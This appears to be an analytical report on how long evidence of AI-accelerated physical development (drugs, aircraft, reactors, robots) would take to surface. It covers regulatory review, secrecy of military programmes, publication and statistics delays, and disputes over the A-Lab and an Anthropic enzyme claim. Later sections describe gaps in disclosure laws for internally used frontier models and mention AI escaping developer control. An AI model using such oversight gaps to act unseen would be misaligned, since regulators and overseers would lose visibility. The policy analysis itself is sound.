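Regulators can greatly shorten their own review. In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher programme to cut review times from about 10–12 months to one or two months for drugs that serve national priorities. Companies may submit most of an application before the trial ends, so reviewers can read much of it early. The FDA reached a decision on one lung cancer drug, Hernexeos, 44 days after filing.

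Daraxonrasib, a pill for pancreatic cancer, moved about as quickly. Its developer, Revolution Medicines (2026), announced on 22 July 2026 that the FDA had accepted the application. Wu (2026) reports in *Revolution drug heralded as a pancreatic cancer breakthrough cleared by FDA* that the agency approved the drug on 26 August, just a month after the company had completed its submission. European regulators took slightly more than 100 days for their scientific assessment, according to Infostart's *Engedélyezett egy hasnyálmirigyrák kezelésére szolgáló gyógyszert az Európai Bizottság* (2026). The time saved came from new procedures at the regulators, so none of this is evidence of physical compression.

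The American programme may not last. In November 2026 BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* cited a Reuters report that the FDA had quietly shelved it after 22 vouchers and 12 approvals. The FDA replied that it was still working on the programme. Even if every drug got a voucher, the nine-year path in the opening example would still take a little over eight years.

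The trial itself is harder to shorten. Daraxonrasib's approval rested on a trial of 500 patients, in which median survival was 13.2 months with the drug and 6.7 months with chemotherapy, according to the FDA (2026). To learn that half of a group lives longer than 13 months, doctors have to wait about 13 months. The FDA is also piloting real-time reporting of trial data, but this would only shorten the time between a result occurring and reviewers seeing it.

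A much better drug does need a smaller trial. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference in survival at the usual 5% significance level, a trial with two equal groups needs about

42 ÷ (ln h)²

deaths, where h is the death rate with the new drug divided by the rate with the old one. A drug that halves the death rate needs about 87 deaths, and one that cuts it by a fifth needs about 840. This supports Amodei's point that validation goes faster when a product works really well. There is a partial offset, since patients on a very good drug die more slowly and the trial has to wait longer for each death.

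Safety testing also requires a minimum number of patients. A company has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand. An accurate computer model of the human body could reduce that number if regulators trusted it, but no such model exists. "We don't have good computer models for patients", the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt said at a Shanghai conference covered by City News Service.

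Still, patients spend only a small part of the eight years taking the drug. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial should last about 40 months, but each patient's treatment lasts only 12. Recruiting patients, final visits and analysis take up most of the rest. More than a year passed between the publication of the Phase 2 results in June 2025 and the first Phase 3 dose in September 2026. AI could plausibly help hospitals find suitable patients, write the protocols and prepare the next trial before the last one ends. Amdahl's law limits what faster discovery can achieve, but that doesn't mean all eight years are fixed.

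### Records that appear before approval

Many drugs become public years before approval, so observers can look for faster design before then. US law requires companies to register most drug trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Phase 1 trials are exempt, but companies tend to register them too, because medical journals generally refuse to publish trials that were not registered at the start. Many companies also announce a new candidate before any trial begins. Insilico announced rentosertib in February 2021, about nine years before the drug could reach patients.

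This is a good objection to the claim that validation hides faster design. In the opening example, companies that became four times faster in 2027 would have a surge of candidates ready in 2028, and it would appear in registries soon afterwards. No such surge had appeared by early 2026. CNA reported that Haque and his colleagues counted 129 AI-enabled candidates in clinical testing in March, up from about 117 eight months before. That is growth of about 16% a year. Haque expects a sharp increase over the next one to three years, and if he is right, it will appear in registries long before it appears in approval lists.

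Registrations leave out most of what an analyst needs, however. A registry entry includes the start date of the trial but not of the project, so it can't be used to calculate how long the design took. It rarely includes how the company found the molecule. Drugmakers who buy a finished candidate have little interest in this either. According to Insilico's co-chief executive Ren Feng, "They don't care whether it was made using AI or by people." Most candidates will fail, so a surge in registrations would show that companies can design drugs faster, but not that the drugs are any good. The trial results that would settle this appear later still, sometimes long after a trial ends.

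Companies can also keep drug candidates secret until they need to test them in people. Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, had raised at least $7.7 billion by November 2026 without starting a trial or naming the drugs it was working on, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*. Outsiders can't tell how many excellent molecules, if any, its AI has produced.

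### Aircraft and reactors

Airliners also need approval before use, but certification hides faster design less than clinical trials do for drugs. Boeing launched the 787 in April 2004, first flew it in December 2009 and received its American type certificate, the approval of the design, in August 2011. Flight testing took 20 months out of more than seven years. The A350 received its European certificate 15 months after its first flight in June 2013.

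If AI cut the time from an aircraft's launch to its first flight from almost six years to two, the gain would be visible before the regulator had finished its work. The stage between first flight and delivery can still get longer. Boeing's 777X first flew in January 2020, and in October 2025 the company postponed the first delivery to 2027, after technical problems and closer scrutiny from a regulator embarrassed by two 737 MAX crashes.

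Nuclear reactors take longer to approve, although approvals are getting faster. NuScale applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for certification of its small reactor at the end of 2016 and received it in January 2023. The commission approved a more powerful version in May 2025, less than two years after accepting that application for review. A presidential order that month set an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors.

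Construction can take much longer than licensing. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence for two new reactors in March 2008 and received it in February 2012, but the first did not enter commercial service until July 2023. An AI that designed a perfect reactor in a day would have saved little of those fifteen years, though outsiders would at least have been able to see the plant being built.

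### Products that need no approval

Many products go on sale without any regulator testing them first. In the United States, a company can generally fly a drone weighing less than 55 pounds without an airworthiness certificate. For most machines sold in the European Union, the manufacturer itself declares that the product meets the safety rules. Engineers still have to test such products, but they can stop as soon as they and their customers are satisfied.

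With weapons, the buyer usually decides how much testing is enough. After the Gulf War began in January 1991, the US Air Force wanted a bomb that could reach deeply buried Iraqi command bunkers. Engineers built the GBU-28 from surplus artillery barrels and an existing guidance system, ran a few tests, and had it ready for combat by the end of February. Peacetime programmes can be very slow even with no outside regulator. The Pentagon signed the main development contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001 and approved full-rate production only in 2024. A military that felt threatened could choose to move faster and test less, as the Air Force did in 1991.

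By Amdahl's law, faster design can shorten development more for these products than for drugs, because design can take up more of the total time. If design and simulation fill 80% of a drone's development time, making them ten times faster speeds up the whole process about 3.6 times. Drug discovery takes one third of a drug's development time, so the same improvement there speeds up the whole process about 1.4 times.

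The validation argument is therefore strongest for medicines and weakest for the goods that matter most in an industrial explosion. Davidson and Hadshar's scenario depends on robots, machine tools and factories, which don't need years of clinical trials. Building permits and grid connections could slow the factories, but governments that want to build quickly can waive permits, as they do in the special economic zones of AI 2027. If robot output doubled every year, it would grow 256-fold in the eight years that the drug in the opening example spends in trials and review.

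## How long could an industrial programme stay secret?

Robots, machine tools and weapons can go into use without years of trials, so outsiders may not hear of a faster way to make them until the maker chooses to disclose it. A firm that has improved its process has good reason to keep it secret. Rivals can buy a product and take it apart, but that won't show them how many weeks the design took or how many prototypes failed. To patent the improvement, the firm would have to publish it.

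Courts may not be able to undo a leak either. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuits of the most advanced chips. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), he filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing with government support. ASML gives only selected employees access to its EUV knowledge.

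States classify weapons so that enemies can't prepare for them, and perhaps also to avoid provoking a response. China is building its own EUV machine because the United States and the Netherlands restrict exports, and publicity could bring tighter restrictions. Reuters' sources said that chains of intermediary companies sometimes hide who is buying the parts.

Openness can also help a rival directly. Around the start of the Second World War, the physicist Rudolf Peierls published a way to calculate how much uranium would sustain an explosive chain reaction. Two Soviet physicists used it to estimate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish.

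Organisations announce their progress to attract investors, customers and recruits, and to build their reputation. Drug companies publicise their time savings, and a small robotics firm that needs money can hardly avoid showing its robots. Recruitment can expose even a secret project. In March 2025 a Chinese optics institute that worked on the EUV machine advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website. But the richest firms and states need publicity least, and they are also the most likely to run a very fast programme.

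### Six secrets and how they came out

| Programme | Achievement | Disclosure | Delay | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Discovered December 1940 | August 1945, discovery papers in 1946 | Almost 5 years | US government, after using the bomb |
| F-117 stealth aircraft | First flight June 1981 | November 1988 | 7 years 5 months | Pentagon announcement |
| Tacit Blue, a single test aircraft | First flight 1982 | 1996 | 14 years | Air Force announcement |
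| Bird of Prey, a single test aircraft | First flight 1996 | 2002 | 6 years | Official unveiling |
| Next-generation fighter demonstrator | First flight 2019 or August 2020 | September 2020 | Weeks to more than a year | An official's speech and interview |
| Chinese EUV prototype | Working early 2025 | December 2025 | Less than a year | Unnamed insiders, through Reuters |

In five of the six cases, a government chose when to reveal the secret. The list can't include anything that is still secret, so the typical delay may well be longer than in these examples.

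The F-117 is the most relevant case because the Air Force hid a small production run as well as a prototype. Lockheed built 59 aircraft in a programme that cost $6.56 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990). Large transport planes delivered the aircraft to a remote base in Nevada at night. About 2,500 military personnel and 1,000 civilians eventually worked there. For eight years, staff flew in each week without telling their families where they were going.

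The secret was partly out before 1988. By 1986 a hobby company was selling a plastic kit of a supposed stealth fighter, though the shape was wrong. According to Aviation Week's *From The Archives*, the Pentagon's first photograph showed the real aircraft only from an oblique angle, and a magazine published a telephoto picture of its full outline five months later.

The F-117 was also developed quickly. It first flew 31 months after full-scale development began and was ready for combat 28 months after that. Lockheed saved time by using engines, brakes and electronics from existing aircraft. Outsiders looking for physical compression in 1981 would have missed this very short design-to-artifact cycle. Even after learning of it, they would have needed to know about the reused parts to explain its speed.

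### A disclosure can leave the speed unclear

In September 2020 the Air Force's acquisition chief, Will Roper, revealed that a full-scale demonstrator for its next fighter had already flown. Outsiders had not expected a first flight for years, according to Defense News' *The US Air Force has built and flown a mysterious full-scale prototype* (2020). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roper’s NGAD Bombshell* (2020) explains that Roper wanted to answer people who doubted digital engineering, the practice of developing an aircraft in detailed computer models before building it.

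The Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Next-Generation Air Dominance Program* (2020) estimated from the movements of senior officials that the aircraft first flew around 21 August 2020. Funding had begun only two years earlier, which the report called unusually fast for a military aircraft. That speed looked like good evidence that software had made aircraft development much faster, but the Air Force had not said that the design was new, and engineers could have saved time by adding new technology to an existing airframe.

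That estimate was probably wrong. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said in 2025 that two demonstrators had first flown in 2019 and 2022 respectively, in an effort that began around 2015. If Roper meant the first one, it took about four years, not two. The budget was public all along, at $9 billion for 2019 to 2025, but even specialists could not tell from it when the project had started or what it had built.

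Experts made the opposite mistake about China's EUV prototype. ASML's chief executive said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. By then a working prototype filled most of a factory floor in Shenzhen. He may still be right about useful machines, because the prototype had not produced any working chips by December. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips.

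Recruits to the project received identity cards in false names and had to use those names with colleagues they already knew. Huawei, which coordinates the work, kept its teams isolated from one another. Despite this secrecy, the project left public traces. One team led by a former ASML specialist filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, and old ASML equipment was on sale in Chinese online auctions. These traces fit together in hindsight, but China had never hidden its wish for better chip machines, and the same traces would also have been consistent with a project that was making no progress.

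### Silence as evidence

Secrecy can reveal a programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet one, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books.

American physicists held back their results. Bernstein recounts in *Secrets* that the discoverers of plutonium sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, which withheld the details until after the war. The journal had so little to print that it went from two issues a month to one, and TIME reported the change openly.

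Flerov was right to infer a secret bomb programme from the lack of American papers on fission, but his evidence was weaker than it now seems. Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because most physicists had moved to other war work, and American physicists might have done the same. Silence is informative only if people would otherwise have published. A sudden gap in university research on robotics or materials would be informative, because universities publish a lot on both. An analyst could learn almost nothing from the silence of factories, which rarely publish how they work.

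The Soviet government also had much better evidence than the absence of papers. In October 1941, six months before Flerov's letter, a Soviet agent in London had passed on a British report that concluded a bomb was possible. Nobody acted on it. German troops were approaching Moscow, and the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a modest research project only in September 1942, and a crash programme only after Hiroshima. The evidence arrived a few months late at most, but the crash programme began almost four years after that.

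### At what size does secrecy fail?

Several test aircraft stayed secret for years because a single prototype needs one hangar, a small team and few suppliers. The F-117 shows that a determined government can hide a few dozen finished products and a few thousand workers, or at least keep them officially unconfirmed. The Chinese EUV project involved thousands of engineers across many companies, plus parts from abroad. Journalists exposed it within a year of the prototype's completion, but about six years after the government started its chip initiative.

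Much larger programmes have kept secrets too. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most Americans first heard of it in August 1945. Soviet intelligence knew far more. Its agents reported that the first test would take place on 10 July 1945 with a yield of about 5 kilotons, but the test happened on 16 July with a yield several times larger.

The Soviet bomb programme was larger still and involved over 600,000 people by 1951, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. The United States knew that the programme existed but had very little information about its progress, and American estimates of when it would succeed varied widely (Holloway, 1996). American aircraft detected fallout within days of the first test in August 1949, and President Truman announced the test in September. Many Americans thought the Soviet Union had been remarkably quick,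 although Soviet scientists had originally promised the bomb for 1947.

These few cases suggest that rival governments or journalists usually learn that a programme exists once it has somewhere between several thousand and a few tens of thousands of participants, though their estimates of when it will succeed may still be wrong by years. Closed states and wartime censorship allow much larger programmes to stay secret.

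A simple model shows why the number of people matters. If each of n insiders has a chance p of exposing the secret in any year, and they act independently, the chance that it survives for t years is about

e^(−pnt)

and the secret has an even chance of surviving for ln 2 ÷ (pn) years. Suppose p is one in 20,000, an invented figure. A programme with 3,500 insiders would then have an even chance of staying secret for about four years, and one with 100,000 insiders for about seven weeks. In practice p varies greatly between countries, and n should include only people who understand what they are working on, which a uranium miner or an isolated engineering team may not.

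If AI and robots reduced the 3,500 insiders to 350, the estimate would rise from four years to forty. Past programmes may therefore make secrecy look harder than it would be for automated industry. But a large automated plant would still need land, electricity, machinery and raw materials, which satellites and supply-chain records can reveal.

The amounts of money involved also limit what secrecy can hide. Averaged over its life, the F-117 programme cost perhaps $1.5 to $2 billion a year in today's money. A year of that spending would pay for roughly 60,000 industrial robots. If a factory bought that many extra robots openly, the growth rate in the IFR's count would double, but the count might not change at all if a government built them for itself. Secrecy could therefore remove one of the best early signs of faster robot production.

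A programme of that size could not easily hide its later growth. It would have to double about six times to reach 0.1% of world output, or around $100 billion a year, and none of the six programmes in the table came close to that scale. In 2026, a source told Reuters that China had begun to produce its own deep-ultraviolet machines, an older and less advanced kind of chip tool. Corporate and recruitment records also showed that two of the companies involved shared a Shanghai address.

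### AI models that only their developers can use

AI developers can hide how good their best models are. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, all from a model it had not released. Outsiders could read the results but could not test the model on other problems. Without the announcement, they would have had little reason to suspect such a model existed.

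A model of this kind might be just as good at designing engines or robot joints. Its developer could use it for months before outsiders could measure what it did. The work would leave few physical traces beyond the data centre, since it would consist of drawings, simulations and instructions.

The secret would become harder to keep once the developer wanted to build something. AI companies mostly don't own foundries or machine shops, so they would need partners. The partners' engineers would see that good designs were arriving unusually fast, but the partners would have their own reasons to keep quiet. A developer that belonged to a large manufacturer, or worked for an army, could keep both the model and the workshop within the same organisation.

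### What developers must disclose

Three American states have passed laws for developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the common core of these laws as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The European Union's AI Act has similar rules.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
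| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours, assess risks from internal use | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to California | Every year from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Notify the Commission of the most capable models, assess their risks, report serious incidents | Not required, though a voluntary code calls for outside evaluations |

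Most of the American dates and deadlines come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, and the date for the Illinois audits comes from Tam's *United States*. Tam adds that Congress has bills to require audits and incident reports but had not passed them by late November 2026.

New York's law comes closest to covering the gap between internal and released models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each quarter ends, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. An assessment from early January could therefore take almost four months to reach officials. The public might learn less, because the law permits some redactions in published documents. California requires similar summaries and exempts them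 from its public-records law.

Faster engineering is not in itself a catastrophic risk under these laws. California defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage through, for example, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or an AI that escapes its developer's control. A developer whose model halved the time needed to design a robot would not have to report it. The developer might have to report AI-run factories if, in its own judgement, it could lose control of them.

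Whistleblower protection has the same limit. Insiders exposed the Chinese EUV project, and insiders at an AI company might expose a fast physical programme. But California protects employees who report serious dangers or breaches of the law, and probably not someone who breaks a confidentiality agreement to reveal only that a new engine took six weeks.

Auditors would see more, but they would mostly check whether a company kept its safety promises. Two California laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 regulate who may audit AI companies, but don't require any company to have an audit. Newsom then issued an order under which independent verifiers might work inside frontier AI companies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. These verifiers could learn what an unreleased model can do in engineering, if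 someone gave them that task and let them report what they found.

The EU's AI Act has a different gap. It applies to models on the European market, and its preamble leaves out a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Act also excludes systems used solely for military purposes.

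SB 53 is meant to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the dilemma behind it: governments may lock in bad policies if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait. But the evidence concerns the models and their developers, while physical compression would happen largely at the companies that use the models. Under New York's law, buying an AI application does not make a company a frontier developer. An aircraft maker could therefore use one to halve its development time without having to report to the state.

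## How long do results take to be published, counted and checked?

Even if an aircraft maker halved its development time and told everyone, outsiders could wait months or years for proof. Someone has to write up the result, statisticians have to count the output, and independent experts have to check the claim.

The cost of a delay depends on how fast the activity grows. If a sector doubles every T years, a figure that is L years old understates its present size by a factor of

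2^(L/T)

If a quantity doubles every year, a six-month-old figure is too low by a factor of about 1.4, and a three-year-old figure is too low by a factor of eight.

### Journals, trial registries and patents

Scientific journals usually ask outside experts to review a paper before accepting it. Björk and Solomon (2013), in *The Publishing Delay in Scholarly Peer-Reviewed Journals*, sampled 2,700 papers and found that the average time from submission to publication ranged from nine months in chemistry to eighteen in business and economics. Some journals have probably become faster since then. But these figures leave out the time researchers spend analysing their data and writing the paper.

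Researchers can skip the wait for a journal by posting a preprint, a paper that no journal has reviewed yet. It usually goes online within a few days.

For clinical trials covered by the US reporting law, companies and universities generally have one year after the main data collection ends to submit results to a public registry. They can get up to about two more years if they are still seeking approval for the product. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. It found that 41% had met the one-year deadline and 36% had not reported at all. The median time from the end of main data collection to submission was 424 days, or about fourteen months.

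Companies often announce the main result well before a journal publishes it. Insilico announced the Phase 2 results of its lung drug rentosertib in November 2024, about seven months before they appeared in a journal. Such announcements usually contain a few favourable numbers, and outside experts need the full paper to judge the rest.

Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the first filing. An American applicant who doesn't want patents abroad can ask the office not to publish the application until it grants the patent. Applicants have to explain how to make the invention, but they don't have to disclose how long the work took or whether AI helped. They can name only humans as inventors, because American courts have ruled that an AI can't be one.

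### A laboratory trial overtaken by newer models

Even a preprint can be out of date on the day it appears. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI chatbots help beginners do practical laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to use either the internet and the leading chatbots or the internet alone. Both groups worked on five tasks for eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, without expert guidance. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

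Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Too few people finished to conclude that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the actual success rate in the group without AI, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. By the standard formula, a 90% chance would have required more than 400 people in each group.

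They also pooled the data from all the tasks in an unplanned analysis. It suggests that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect could therefore be anywhere from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. The people with AI succeeded at one task about six days earlier, which is the closest the trial came to measuring physical compression. There was no significant time saving on the other tasks or on the core sequence.

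The preprint came out on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. Participants had mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available to them two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. By the time the preprint appeared, all three companies had released newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3).

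Hong and colleagues acknowledge that newer tools and more practised users could change the result. They add that trained researchers may benefit more than beginners, because experts can recognise a wrong answer. Even if participants could start immediately, repeating the trial with today's models would take about eight months at the same pace.

### Why statistics trail events

Official statistics can be much older than a preprint. The detailed American input-output tables that Binder used in August 2026 still covered 2017. The Census Bureau surveys businesses for these tables every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis then takes years to assemble them. It published the 2017 set in 2023. A sector that had doubled every year since 2017 would have been about 500 times as large by August 2026.

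The age of the tables matters less for Binder's purpose, because he wanted to know how much steel or electricity each industry needs, and such requirements change slowly. But tables this old would be nearly useless for detecting a sudden change. If automated factories began to multiply in 2028, the first detailed tables to include them would cover 2032. Those tables would come out in 2038 if the BEA again took six years. The BEA also publishes less detailed tables every year, but they would combine the new factories with many ordinary ones.

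Other statistics come out much sooner. The Federal Reserve publishes an index of American industrial output about two weeks after each month ends, and the BEA publishes its first estimate of quarterly national output after about a month. The BEA then revises this estimate twice within two months, again in later annual updates, and more thoroughly about every five years. On average, the annualised growth rate has ended up more than a percentage point away from the first estimate. If a sector that made up 1% of the economy doubled in size, it would add one percentage point to growth, which a revision of that size could hide.

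The table shows how much a sector that doubles every year would grow while people wait for each kind of record.

| Record | Usual delay | Growth during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| US industrial output | Two weeks after the month ends | 1.03 times |
| First estimate of US national output | One month after the quarter ends | 1.06 times |
| The IFR's yearly count of industrial robots | About nine months after the year ends | 1.7 times |
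| Paper in a chemistry journal | Nine months after submission | 1.7 times |
| Trial results in the US registry | Fourteen months after the main data collection | 2.2 times |
| Patent application | Eighteen months after the first filing | 2.8 times |
| Detailed US input-output tables | About six years after the year they cover | 64 times |

Most of these delays are short enough to leave years of warning if the doubling time stays at a year. They become serious if growth accelerates, or if the statistics that are published quickly don't measure the right thing.

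Official statistics are likely to miss whether AI has sped up physical projects. Statistical offices classify a factory by what it makes, not by how its engineers designed the product or who runs the machines. A robot that AI designed in six weeks counts the same as one that people designed in three years. The Census Bureau has asked American businesses about their use of AI every two weeks since 2023, but a firm that uses a chatbot to write letters can truthfully answer yes, so the survey can show how widely AI has spread but not whether it has shortened any project.

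Falling prices could also hide growth. If a robot's price fell by half each time output doubled, sales in dollars would not rise. Statisticians correct for price changes, but they struggle with new products that have no earlier price to compare. Similarly, Binder avoids converting his forecasts into national output because an industrial explosion would drastically change the prices that any conversion needs. Counts of robots, tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours would be more reliable than dollar figures.

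### Two years to check seventeen days of experiments

A published result can also be wrong. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. Software chose recipes for new materials, robots mixed and heated the powders, and more software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. According to Chemistry World, the team reported that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. If engineers could make useful materials this fast, that would be an impressive example of physical compression.

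Chemists objected soon after publication. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reported that the laboratory's co-leader, Gerbrand Ceder, replied with further evidence but conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray data better. In 2024 Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They doubted the automated analysis and argued that the software had ignored disorder, in which different atoms share the same positions in a crystal. A program that assigns every atom a fixed place can misidentify a known, disordered material as a new one.

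In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded formally to the concerns about identification and novelty. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of the field, the original conclusion was correct for 36 of the 40 reported successes, and the other four were inconclusive. The revised paper describes 36 compounds from 57 targets and claims only that they were new to the prediction software, not to science.

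The correction appeared in 2026, more than two years after the paper, so the checking took over forty times as long as the experiments. The original count of compounds the robots made was roughly right, but the more important claim that the compounds were new was wrong.

Doubts about novelty have continued. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites a critique from the same year, which found that some compounds predicted by MatterGen, a Microsoft model that proposes new materials, were already in the training data. The rest of the field has not matched the A-Lab's pace either. According to *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026), computers now predict materials orders of magnitude faster than chemists make them, and automated synthesis has not considerably changed the overall rate of discovery.

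### Anthropic's enzyme and the Copenhagen group

A dispute in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to measure the time AI has saved. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a discovery that AI agents made with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and narrowed more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme to 20 candidates, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Anthropic said this would take an expert weeks or months.

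One agent noticed repeated stretches of DNA beside an enzyme gene in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Scientists already knew of the enzyme, but Anthropic claimed that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the system around it, including the repeats and a second protein, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*.

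Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, although no journal had reviewed the work and nobody knew what the system did.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had already found the same thing. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that the group had studied the system for four years without publishing and had shared its research with Claude. Mestre had put drafts of his dissertation into a private Claude account. He told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more plausible that the company's scientists had contributed more knowledge and direction than the announcement implied.

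Anthropic has said that it did not train the model on users' conversations, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that it used Mestre's work. Mestre's preferred explanation has some indirect support. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas, pointed out that four of the six people who wrote Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists. The paper's lead author used to work for Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR. People with that background could have told the agents which enzymes to look at, even without knowing what they would find.

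The 21 hours cover only the computer search, so comparing them with the four years, which gives a speed-up of more than 1,600 times, doesn't show how much AI shortened the whole project. Human scientists did all the laboratory experiments, and Anthropic had formed the research group in the spring. The Copenhagen researchers probably also spent much of the four years on other work. Much of the search's speed came from running 950 agents at once. Over 21 hours, they worked a total of almost 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person.

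Publication delay made the dispute worse. The Copenhagen group had not published its results when Anthropic made its announcement, so outsiders had no human result to compare with Claude's. Human progress can be as hard to see as AI progress, and AI then gets credit for finding things that people already knew.

An outside team could test the competing explanations by repeating the search with a model trained before Mestre shared his drafts, and with less expert instruction. That might take only days of computing, but the team would need Anthropic's cooperation. Learning what the enzyme system does will require slow laboratory work, no matter who found it first.

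### Was it AI that saved the time?

Even if everyone agrees that a company developed a new engine in half the usual time, AI may not be the reason. The company might have hired more engineers, chosen an easier design or reused old parts, as Lockheed did with the F-117. Novo Nordisk's report of faster molecule design is open to the same doubt, because things other than AI may have changed between the old and new projects.

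Random assignment solves this problem, which is why the trial by Hong and colleagues is valuable despite its small numbers. A company could do something similar by choosing at random which of its projects get a new AI system. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, it would need roughly

16σ² ÷ (ln r)²

projects in each group. Here r is the typical duration with AI divided by the duration without it, and σ measures how much durations vary, as the standard deviation of their logarithms. If σ is 0.5, an invented but plausible value, the company would need about 360 projects per group to detect a saving of 10%, about 30 for a saving of 30%, and only eight or nine if AI halved the time.

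Large savings are therefore much easier to prove than small ones, so evidence of dramatic compression could come earlier. A maker of robot parts might have enough projects to run such a test within a year or two. Boeing and Airbus have launched only a few all-new airliners this century, so a test on whole aircraft would be impossible.

Most companies have little reason to withhold a useful tool from half their engineers, so analysts will usually have to compare firms or projects that chose AI with others that didn't. But well-run firms may adopt AI first, and they would have been faster anyway. An analyst can reduce this bias by checking whether a firm's projects shortened more after it adopted AI than those of similar firms that adopted it later.

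Early comparisons are also likely to exaggerate how much time AI saves. Imagine that a firm starts using AI in January 2027 and an analyst looks at its finished projects in January 2029. Every finished project that began with AI took less than two years, because the slower ones are still running. The projects that began before the firm used AI include some that took five years. AI would appear to shorten projects considerably even if it had no effect on their length.

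To avoid this mistake, an analyst has to include unfinished projects, as Hong and colleagues did by counting participants who never completed a task. That requires the start date of every project, including those the company later cancelled. Companies have these records but rarely publish them.

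## Which physical signs would appear before finished products?

The best reply to the late-evidence argument is that nobody can expand an industry quickly without visible preparation. Denain and Rivière estimate what it would take to make 10 million humanoids a year. The factories would need about 110 million square feet of floor space, roughly as much as 20 plants the size of Tesla's Texas factory. Building them would take around 40,000 people, and another 40,000 to 120,000 would work in them. The factories' owners would also have to order machine tools, motors and gears, and arrange an electricity supply, before they could make the first robot.

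Anyone watching these preparations wouldn't have to wait for sales figures or national accounts. The table lists the signs in a typical order, though companies often apply for permits before they order machines. The lead times are rough estimates.

| Sign | What observers can measure | Who publishes it | Lead over regular output | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and laboratory cycles | Time, or number of experiments, from start to finished design | Companies and researchers, when they choose to | One year to several | An easier project, or a clock that starts late |
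| Prototypes | Date of the first working sample, gaps between versions | Companies and journalists | Months to years | A hand-built demonstration |
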